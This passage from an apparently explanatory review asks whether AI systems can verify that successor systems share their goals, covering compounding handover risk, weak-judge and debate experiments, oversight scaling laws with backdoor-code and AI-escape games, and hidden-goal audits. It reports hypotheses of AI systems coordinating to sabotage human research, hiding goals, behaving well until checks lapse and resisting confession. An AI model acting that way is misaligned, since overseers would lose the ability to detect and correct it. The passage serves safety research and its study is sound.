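| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 86.7% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

To keep the total chance of error below 1% over 20 generations, each approval would need an error rate of about 1 in 2,000. An agent that made a billion changes to itself would need an error rate of about 1 in 100 billion per change. Supporters of the research on proofs have argued that only formal proof could give that much confidence.

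The calculation treats every wrong approval as final. This assumption is too pessimistic if people or an earlier trusted system can still notice and undo the mistake. It is realistic after a full handover, because a successor with the wrong goals would choose the next system to serve those goals.

#### Do smaller steps help?

Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps. If it also halves the chance of error per step, the total risk stays the same: 40 steps with a 0.5% error rate carry the same 18% risk as 20 steps with a 1% rate. If the error rate falls to a quarter, the total risk falls to about 10%. But some errors, such as those caused by a bug in the approval software, may not depend on the size of the step. If the error rate stays at 1%, the total risk over 40 steps rises to 33%. The critic's argument therefore holds only if the chance of error falls faster than the size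 of the step.

The argument could also work if each generation were better than the last at choosing its successor. One commenter on Payor's post suggested requiring only a high probability of safety, with the permitted chance of error shrinking each generation. If the chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, their total stays below 2% however long the chain is. Payor replied that one would need a reason to believe the probabilities are sensible for the safety questions at issue. There would be few past handovers to learn from.

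The chance that an approved successor has the wrong goals depends on training as well as on checking. Suppose training gives one candidate in ten the wrong goals, and the check catches nine out of ten of those and never rejects a good candidate. About 1.1% of approved successors then have the wrong goals. If training instead gives nine candidates in ten the wrong goals, and the developers keep trying until one passes the same check, the approved successor has the wrong goals about 47% of the time.

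#### Shared errors and the first system

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because each system may inherit blind spots from the one that trained it. Shared blind spots can lower the chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain. With 20 generations that each have a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake is 1% if they would all err in the same circumstances, about 18% if their errors are independent, and 20% if no two would ever err in the same circumstances.

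A second checker with the same blind spots as the first adds little protection, and a shared weakness might stay hidden until successors reach a certain level of ability. Ten good handovers would then be very weak evidence that the eleventh will go well, and later systems trained by the earlier ones might not notice what went wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the first system is trustworthy. If there is an 80% chance of that and an 82% chance that all of the next 20 approvals are correct, the chain has about a 65% chance of staying sound. A first system with the wrong goals could pass every test while it was too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, and one commenter warned against mistaking systems that are not yet dangerous for systems that are aligned. The critic accepts that this first step needs a separate argument. It depends largely on whether the first systems as capable as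 people will scheme, and he thinks that question is too messy for great confidence either way.

### Would an AI decline to build a successor?

If AI systems cannot reliably align their successors, they may have reasons not to build them. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people: a capable system can have almost any goal, almost any goal gives it a reason to gain resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to make sure it has the right goal. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same argument more briefly and concludes that a misaligned AI could improve itself rapidly only if it had solved alignment for itself.

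Salib gives two reasons why an AI could not ensure that it can trust a successor just by copying the formula that its developers used to reward it in training. First, if the formula rewards a system for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same formula would compete with the original for metal. Second, a system may learn a goal that differs from the formula. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which each required a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so the AI learned to gather every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

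An AI trained to make paper clips could come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same formula, came to value casting it. The successor would make more paper clips but would fail by the first system's values. To pass on its real goal, the first system would have to find that goal among the billions of numbers in its own network, and people already have this problem with AI systems.

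Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI systems and aligning them. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a while at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide. They might coordinate to sabotage human research on more capable systems.

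Readers of a shorter version of the essay pointed out that many improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals, such as using faster processors, gathering better information, or running temporary copies of itself that it deletes after a task. Salib replies that such changes are less likely to transform what a system can do, and that a very large increase in speed could change how it behaves. But if many modest improvements add up, a system could become far more capable without taking the step that Salib thinks it would refuse.

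Competition could also make the risk worth taking, because a system that people are going to replace anyway loses little by helping to build a successor that might share its goals. A system that follows instructions without caring about its own future would have no reason to resist. Salib's argument applies only to systems that pursue goals and understand that a successor might not share them. People could still use narrower tools to build more capable AI, which he considers a serious danger.

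By the same reasoning, an existing system that does have the goals people intend should be honest about what it can verify. If it cannot tell whether a successor shares those goals, it should refuse to approve the successor and explain why. Refusing would help only if its developers were willing to stop. A refusal also would not show that the system itself was trustworthy, since a system with the wrong goals would have its own reasons to keep an uncontrolled successor from replacing it.

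## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

An AI system needs some idea of how often its own checks go wrong to decide sensibly whether to approve a successor. Researchers have measured how well language models check their own and one another's work, mostly on questions with known answers so that they can score the judge. Nobody has an answer key for a successor's goals, so researchers studying goals first train a model to have a particular hidden goal and then test whether auditors can find it.

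### Checking answers and producing them

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a language model gains by checking its own answers. The model answers each question 128 times and scores every answer, and a filter discards low-scoring answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and its check passes 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones pass. About 57% of the answers that pass are right, up from 40%, so the gap is 17 percentage points. That is a useful improvement, but the check still passes 40% of the wrong answers. A gap above zero means only that right answers pass more often than wrong ones, which is a much weaker property than soundness.

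Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on school and competition mathematics. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of checking, even though these models solved some of the problems. For larger models, the researchers also calculated a relative gap, which is the gap divided by the room left for improvement. With some methods of checking, the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used to train the model.

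They then had models check other models' answers. For a given answering model, a stronger checker gave a larger gap. The gap shrank when the same checker judged a stronger model, because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to detect. When a smaller model checked a larger one, the gap was sometimes not positive, so accepting the larger model's answers unchecked would have worked just as well.

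#### Tasks where checking did not help

Song and colleagues used 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, which ought to favour checking because a solution needs only twelve checks, one for each row, column and box. Of four Qwen-2 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), improved by checking its solutions. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models could not reason well enough to apply the rules, even with explicit instructions for checking. Classical complexity theory does not account for such a lack of skill.

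The gap was also nearly zero on 3,610 factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and checking raised that by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model having either learned a fact in training or not, so that checking adds little information.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that the gap between recognising a fact and recalling it depends on how much a model has read about that fact. They invented 150 facts, for example that something called Hoibalbali cures a certain disease, and trained eight models on sentences that stated them. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. With more training, recall usually caught up. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition faded more slowly.

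The same pattern appeared in much larger models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but when asked to check a given score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. This gap between answering and checking remained with longer reasoning.

These findings are probably compatible with the earlier ones. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check its own mistakes. A model that has learned something false will tend to give it as an answer and also to confirm it when checking. An existing AI system may therefore be good at rejecting a successor's false claims in general but bad at rejecting the ones that match its own errors.

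Davidson and colleagues also found that models can accept two incompatible answers. After they retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave only the new answer to an open question, but confirmed both the old and the new answer when asked whether each was right. The new training data did not include any statement that the old answer was now wrong. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were more likely to accept the wrong song for a chart position if that song held the position a week earlier or later.

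A second judge does not necessarily fix this. On questions about daily values of the S&P 500 share index, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were each more than 90% accurate, but both failed on the same question more than twice as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

### Combining many unreliable judges

Judges whose errors differ can be far more reliable together than separately. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines the scores of 33 judges. Some are language models instructed to grade answers, and others are reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is. In the main experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered each question 100 times and Weaver chose one of the answers. The four tests covered mathematics, science and general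 knowledge. The hardest for this model was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| How the answer was chosen | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| A perfect judge | 81.0% | 91.9% |

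Even a perfect judge can't pick a right answer to a question if all 100 candidate answers are wrong. On GPQA Diamond, at least one candidate was right for 81% of the questions, and Weaver picked a right answer for 89% of those.

Taking a plain average worked badly because some judges are much better than others. Weaver gives more weight to the better ones, which it identifies almost without an answer key. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and two of them are right 80% of the time and the third 70%. The first two agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree 68% of the time. The third agrees with each of them 62% of the time. If every judge does better than chance, these three rates of agreement are enough to calculate how often each judge is right. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, and needs the right answers to only about 1% of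 the questions to estimate how often answers are right overall.

The calculation fails if judges make the same mistakes. Two copies of a mediocre judge would always agree, so the method would overrate both. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less than the one before, partly because the judges had similar biases on hard questions. The Llama model's answers also weren't designed to fool the judges. A successor that exploited a weakness shared by all 33 judges could produce a wrong answer that they all rated highly, and their agreement would raise Weaver's estimate that the answer was correct.

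Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the term "generation-verification gap" differently from Song and colleagues. They mean the difference between the success rate with a perfect judge and the success rate with the actual judge, which for Weaver is 91.9 − 87.7 = 4.2 points. Good checking makes this gap small but Song and colleagues' gap large, so the two sets of numbers cannot be compared directly.

The word "weak" in the title refers to the judges' unreliability. Some had 72 billion parameters, slightly more than the model whose answers they judged. In a second version, the generator and the judges all had at most 8 billion parameters. Weaver's choices in that version were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the most common answer. This is good evidence that judges about as capable as the generator can improve on its answers, but neither version tests judges that are all much less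 capable.

In a further experiment, Saad-Falcon and colleagues did use a much smaller judge, a model with 400 million parameters that they trained to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, but it had learned from the scores of much larger models on questions from the same tests. A small system can apparently check a large one's answers with little compute after it has been trained on scores from more capable judges. An existing system checking a successor more capable than any earlier system would have no such judges to learn from.

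### Weak judges who watch a debate

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Language-model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without any help and 76% after a debate. For human judges, accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations, so a debater could not pass off an invented quotation as genuine.

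Those judges lacked information, but a system judging its successor may have all of it and still be unable to follow the argument. Zachary Kenton and colleagues included this situation in a larger study the same year, using judges that were weaker models than the debaters. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports that debate worked better in that study than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. It also reports that debate gave only a limited improvement over judges who answered the questions by themselves.

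Kenton and colleagues suggested that this was partly because they had not trained their models to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues later trained models to debate, and the judges' accuracy rose. It did not rise when they trained a single consultant to be more persuasive, which supports the idea that the improvement comes from competition. Their experiment covered only question answering, so it is weak evidence about longer work such as a research project.

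### Training provers to be easy to check

A judge can also do better if the stronger model learns to produce work that the judge can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a smaller model to verify. The stronger model sometimes had to write a correct solution and sometimes a wrong one that would pass as correct. Over several rounds of training, its attempts at correct solutions became more accurate and the smaller model became harder to fool.

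The smaller model could only read a solution and give its verdict, which in theory limits a verifier to checking claims in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore designed training games in which the verifier asks questions. The prover is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts, even if the claim is false, and the verifier is rewarded for judging correctly. Another version has two provers that cannot communicate with each other.

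One theorem shows that, for any problem with a valid interactive proof, the valid proof systems correspond to certain equilibria of the game between prover and verifier. In these equilibria, the verifier commits first to a strategy that minimises its error on the worst input, given that the prover will make its best response. Ordinary training minimises the average error instead, and it may not find an equilibrium. So the theorem gives training a target but does not guarantee that a trained verifier will be sound.

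#### Tests on graphs and code

In a small experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same except for the arrangement of the points. The researchers made some verifiers too small to solve this alone, but these could still learn to solve it by questioning a prover. A simple strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that only received a message did not improve, because they could not ask questions.

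In the main experiment, which was more realistic, GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. Each task had a correct program and one with a subtle bug, typically inserted by changing only seven characters. After training, verifiers that could question one or two provers were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

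Part of this advantage came from the training method. The researchers had trained models only on cases in which the verifier guessed correctly, and the verifier working alone had come to reject too many programs. When they replaced some of its guesses with the right answers during training, its accuracy rose a lot, but the average accuracy of the verifiers that interacted with provers changed little.

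Average accuracy also hides the errors that matter most for soundness. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each verifier ten times on every program and counted the programs on which it was wrong every time. Rerunning the verifier doesn't correct these errors, so a dishonest prover could exploit them repeatedly. Most of the protocols reduced the number of such programs, and the version with two separate provers reduced it most. The improved training reduced the number further for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their current methods as a guarantee of safety.

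#### Models that supply their own certificates

Noga Amit and colleagues avoided the problem of an unreliable verifier by using a fixed, ordinary algorithm as the verifier and training only the prover. Their "self-proving" models learn to give an answer along with a proof that the algorithm accepts. In one example, the model computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both.

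The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. The verifier can confirm that 18 divides both, but it also needs evidence that no larger number does. The model can supply the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, and the verifier only has to check the arithmetic. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 18 and can't be larger than 18.

The verifier is sound for every input, regardless of the model's training or goals. Training affects only how often the model proves a right answer. A successor of this kind would be safe to rely on for any task with such a verifier. But someone has to write the verifier by hand for each task, and that requires an exact definition of a right answer.

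### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often oversight succeeds as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had many pairs of models play games in which one tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They then gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

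1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

This gives 50% for equal ratings, 24% if the overseer is 200 points behind and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. They expected models too weak to play a game to do equally badly, the game ratings of more capable models to rise in a straight line with general rating, and the best models to level off once they played perfectly. The results of a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they fitted either a straight line or a line with a flat part, whichever described the results better.

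| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the true answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
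| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI system from escaping in a story | Monitors improve, the AI system hardly does | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap in general ratings means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Debate also helped less on one of the four sets of questions, where better judges barely outperformed worse ones.

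In the code game, more capable attackers won more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. Even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. The 10% estimate must therefore come from extending the fitted lines to more capable models than the experiment tested.

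#### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table are for a chain of overseers, each checking a model slightly more capable than itself, with the number of steps chosen to maximize the chance of success.

Engels and colleagues illustrate this with a final model whose general rating is 500 points above the first overseer's and whose rating in the game is 300 points above the overseer's. Each point of general ability adds one point in either role, so an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. With n steps, each overseer faces an opponent that is 500/n points more capable.

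| Steps | Overseer's rating compared with its opponent's | Success per step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 lower | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 lower | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 higher | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 higher | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | 150 higher | 70% | 3% |

The chain is most likely to succeed with two steps, and even then it fails more than four times out of five. However small the steps, an overseer with a 200-point advantage wins at most 76% of the time, because that is its success rate against an equally capable opponent. A long chain therefore almost certainly fails. For a chain of 20 small steps to succeed 90% of the time, each overseer would need to win about 99.5% of the time, which requires an advantage of more than 900 points.

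The exact percentages deserve little confidence. The calculation multiplies the chances for each step as if they were independent, although a mistake at one step could affect the next. It also assumes that neither line levels off for models more capable than those in the experiment, and that winning the game is enough to make the overseen model a trustworthy overseer. But catching a model misbehaving does not give it good goals, and neither does failing to find anything wrong.

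The models in these games also misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. In Wargames, another language model decided whether each escape plan worked, so the result depended partly on what made a plausible story. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. Their method would be more informative with realistic tasks and with models trained to deceive.

### Overseers that check less as trust grows

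In all these experiments, the judge either has to check everything or gets no reward for saving effort. A real overseer with limited time has to decide what to check. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies that choice in a game where four agents must find a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent solves one puzzle and can pay a coin to look at another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, a random agent dies.

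Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a simple script. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. When the script always gave the right answer, the four more capable of the six models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than their versions without memory. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game, compared with 4.9 without memory, and GPT-5.1 made 0.4, compared with 2.8. The two smaller models reduced their checking much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.7 checks per game, compared with 6.2 without memory.

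The counts include checks on all teammates, so the models may have come to trust their own copies as well as the script. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and Chen ran the version with a perfectly reliable script only five times per model. After a failure, two of the models that cut their checking most targeted their checks well, concentrating on the agent that had failed. The two Claude models instead checked the whole team more.

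Checking less was a good strategy in this game. GPT-5.1 scored highest in every version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest and almost always died because nobody had submitted a password. But the script's errors followed a fixed schedule, regardless of whether anyone was checking. A successor with the wrong goals could work honestly until its overseer stopped checking, and then misbehave.

In a similar test, Chen made the script right for three games and then wrong for two. The models increased their checking again, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 2.5 checks per game. They could do so because the game continued and the failures left traces, which may not be true after a full handover.

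### Audits for a hidden goal

Experiments on auditing a model's goals need a way to score the auditors. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a language model a goal so that they could check the auditors' answers against it. They then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model. The teams did not know the goal or how the model had acquired it.

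The goal was to do whatever reward models would score highly, even if users didn't want it. To give the model this goal, the researchers first trained it on invented documents that described flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that this second stage had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

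Three of the teams had access to the model's internal numbers and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. Their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. One failure does not prove that the task was impossible without the extra access, but it is consistent with the theory that an auditor who can only test a system is in a much worse position than one who can look inside it. This gives an existing AI system good reason to require access to its successor's network and training records before approving it.

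But in this case the training data contained the invented documents, which described the flaws that the model exploited, so an auditor who found them had most of the explanation. If a model acquired a goal by accident, because a reward in training happened to favour it, the training data might contain no such documents. The auditors were also experienced researchers, at least as capable overall as the model.

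AI systems have since taken over some of this work. In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they do not disclose when asked, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. An AI agent investigates each model with a set of tools. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent, apparently because it did not use that evidence well. An existing system may therefore gain little from access to a successor's internal workings if it lacks the skill to use that access.

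The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It did better with models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than with those that had learned it from examples, and further training against confessing made the models harder to audit. In both studies, the hidden behaviours were ones that people had thought of and knew how to instil. If the planting method affects difficulty this much, a success rate on planted goals is weak evidence about goals that nobody chose. An auditor in these experiments also has reason to expect that there is something to find, and the researchers can check its findings against what they planted. There is no such record for a real successor, so if an auditor finds nothing, nobody can check whether it missed something.

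## Checks now used on stronger systems

People already check the work of AI systems that can do things the checker cannot. Lean checks proofs that AI systems write, cryptographic proofs show which model produced an answer, and alignment assessments test new models for bad behaviour. These checks differ in how exactly the claim being checked can be stated. Mathematical theorems are the most exact, followed closely by claims about which computation a company ran. Alignment assessments deal with the least exact claims, and they are the only one of the three checks that concerns goals.

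### Proofs that nobody has to read

Someone writes a theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, which can come from a person or an AI system. Lean expands the proof into steps that each apply a fixed rule, and a small program called the kernel checks them. If a proof uses an earlier theorem, that every multiple of 4 is even, to conclude that 12 is even, the kernel confirms that the earlier theorem has a proof and that the new proof establishes that 12 is a multiple of 4. The check does not depend on why the prover chose this step.

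The kernel is therefore a weak verifier in the classical sense, and its result does not depend on whether the prover is honest. People need to trust only the kernel and the axioms. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a false proof that exploited a bug in one would probably fail in another.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a very large example of this. Mathematicians had been working since 2024 on a Lean proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's model Claude produced one in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take about five months.

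A reader needs to review only the final theorem, the definitions it uses and the axioms. For Fermat's Last Theorem, those definitions cover whole numbers, addition and powers. An intermediate theorem that means something other than its name suggests can't make the final one false. The axioms matter because Lean lets an author add new ones or leave a gap marked as unproved, and a dishonest prover could add the theorem itself as an axiom. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps.

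### Does the formal statement match what people meant?

A dishonest prover that cannot fool the kernel could still try to prove the wrong theorem. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A reader who forgets this may misunderstand an ordinary-looking formula. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A long list of technical conditions could hide the fact that nothing satisfies them all.

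The problem also arises when everyone is honest. Lean's presentation describes an AI system that translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, into Lean and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back the original, as long as the data fits within a chosen size limit. But the same theorem would hold for a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged. It does not guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, or that the program finishes in a reasonable time.

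Developers could state these requirements as further theorems because everyone knows what a compression program is for, but nobody can yet state the requirements for a successor's goals this way.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain issues. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version.

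OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on reporting by Retraction Watch, OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, and a company representative said about half of the results had been released without full verification.

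Three withdrawals out of 722 do not give an error rate, because outside mathematicians had barely started reading. The corrections illustrate what Lean can and cannot catch. Its kernel would reject a formal proof with a sign error, but it cannot check whether a theorem states what its author intended, and some of the revisions clarified what a paper claimed or which assumptions it needed.

Formal proofs also make it less important to know where a result came from. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing resources. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and the panel has not endorsed the results. Neither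 fact affects a proof that the kernel has accepted, but someone deciding which of the informal proofs deserve months of study would have good reason to ask how they were produced.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A customer who sends a prompt to an AI company can't tell which model wrote the answer. The company could save money by using a smaller model or by storing the model's weights (the numbers set by training) less precisely. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that rules this out. The company publishes a hash that fixes the weights. With each answer, it sends a succinct argument, based on sum-check and hash functions, that a model with exactly those weights produced the answer from the customer's prompt.

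The claim has to be exact, which is difficult with ordinary AI software. Computers round the results of most calculations in a neural network, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order depends on details such as how many requests the computer handles at once. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which can then change every later word.

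Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and has one correct result for every rounding. Because the system calculates with remainders, it also has to keep these numbers within limits. Otherwise, a prover could pass off a wrong number that leaves the same remainder as the right one. The whole-number version is a slightly different model, and on a standard set of texts its top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original 32-billion-parameter model's at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies to the whole-number version, so the company has to serve that version to its customers.

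### The largest models proved so far

By late 2026 the largest model with such a proof was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. Anthropic's system FlashProve produced the proof. *Maverick* (2026), a paper with the same name as the model, reports the time taken to prove one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Solberg's largest models have about 32 billion parameters, and the proof covers every token of the answer. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for the older system zkLLM, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports timings for DeepProve on a very small model.

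| System | Model's parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 270 million | 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | 5.1 s |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | About 21 s |

The researchers used different hardware and proved different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve is also much faster when it handles 24 prompts of this length together, processing about 111 tokens per second, or about nine seconds per prompt.

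Claims about other large models are weaker. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test on Llama-2-70B, but its method proves only a sample of the model's layers, and the result comes from a single run. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes a system for a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but reports times only for separate components. One matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or nearly 57 hours.

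Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and the proof is about 135 megabytes. Roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so a company that wanted to keep them secret could not use this method for long. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes.

#### A cheaper check for one customer

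A customer who doesn't need to convince anyone else can check the work with much less computation. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying a table of weights by a list of numbers. If the table has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 5) and the list is (4, 7), the company should return 2 × 4 + 1 × 7 = 15 and 3 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 47.

Beforehand, the customer picks two secret random numbers, say 10 and 3, multiplies the first row by 10 and the second by 3, and adds the results, which gives (29, 25). When the answer arrives, the customer compares 29 × 4 + 25 × 7 with 10 × 15 + 3 × 47. Both are 291. If the customer picks the secret numbers from a large range, a company that doesn't know them is very unlikely to find a wrong answer that passes. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the check takes about 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million.

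*Maverick* uses a version of this idea, and the company's computers do no work beyond running the model. But the customer has to keep the numbers secret and so can't use the check to convince anyone else.

#### Checking a sample of the computation

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the company's ordinary software as it is and proving only a random sample of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. A company that faked half the work would pass each random check with probability one half. Its chance of passing 105 checks would be 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even with 2⁶⁴ attempts it would have less than a one in a trillion chance of success.

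This protects customers against companies that save money by switching to a much cheaper model. But Song acknowledges that with the default settings, a company could fake just under half of the work on every answer without violating the guarantee. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work takes 691 checks for every 105 at the default settings. Sampling cannot rule out one false entry, as with a judge's answers about a million clauses, and a single changed word can turn "do not delete the files" into an instruction to delete them. The claim is also less exact than Solberg's, since it is only that most of the computation is approximately right.

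### A valid proof of a harmful action

The proof shows which computation the successor's weights carried out, and the successor's goals are part of that computation. A successor with the wrong goals could therefore supply a valid proof with every harmful action. For example, Song explicitly says the guarantee does not cover a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning.

Such proofs could still help an existing AI system that has assessed a successor. The existing system could record the hash of the weights it examined and require a proof with each later answer. If someone replaced or retrained the successor, the new weights would not match the hash, which would show that the assessment no longer applied. But if the assessment had missed a hidden goal in the successor, the proofs would only confirm that the same successor was still in use.

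### What an alignment assessment measures

AI companies test new models for behaviour such as deception, sabotage and helping with crimes, and publish the results in documents called system cards. Other AI models do much of the testing, because people cannot read enough conversations. Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, uses one model to invent a situation and play the people in it over several turns, and another to grade what the model under test did.

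A good result supports a claim such as "in these situations, this grader rarely saw bad behaviour", but it does not extend to untested situations. The grader can also be wrong, because a model that grades conversations has to judge what counts as deception, whereas a Lean kernel applies fixed rules.

#### AI systems that repair measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much AI systems can do once people have decided what to measure. It covered ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method to reduce it in a small open model. An agent could train the model for about 30 minutes, see its scores and try again, for up to 48 hours.

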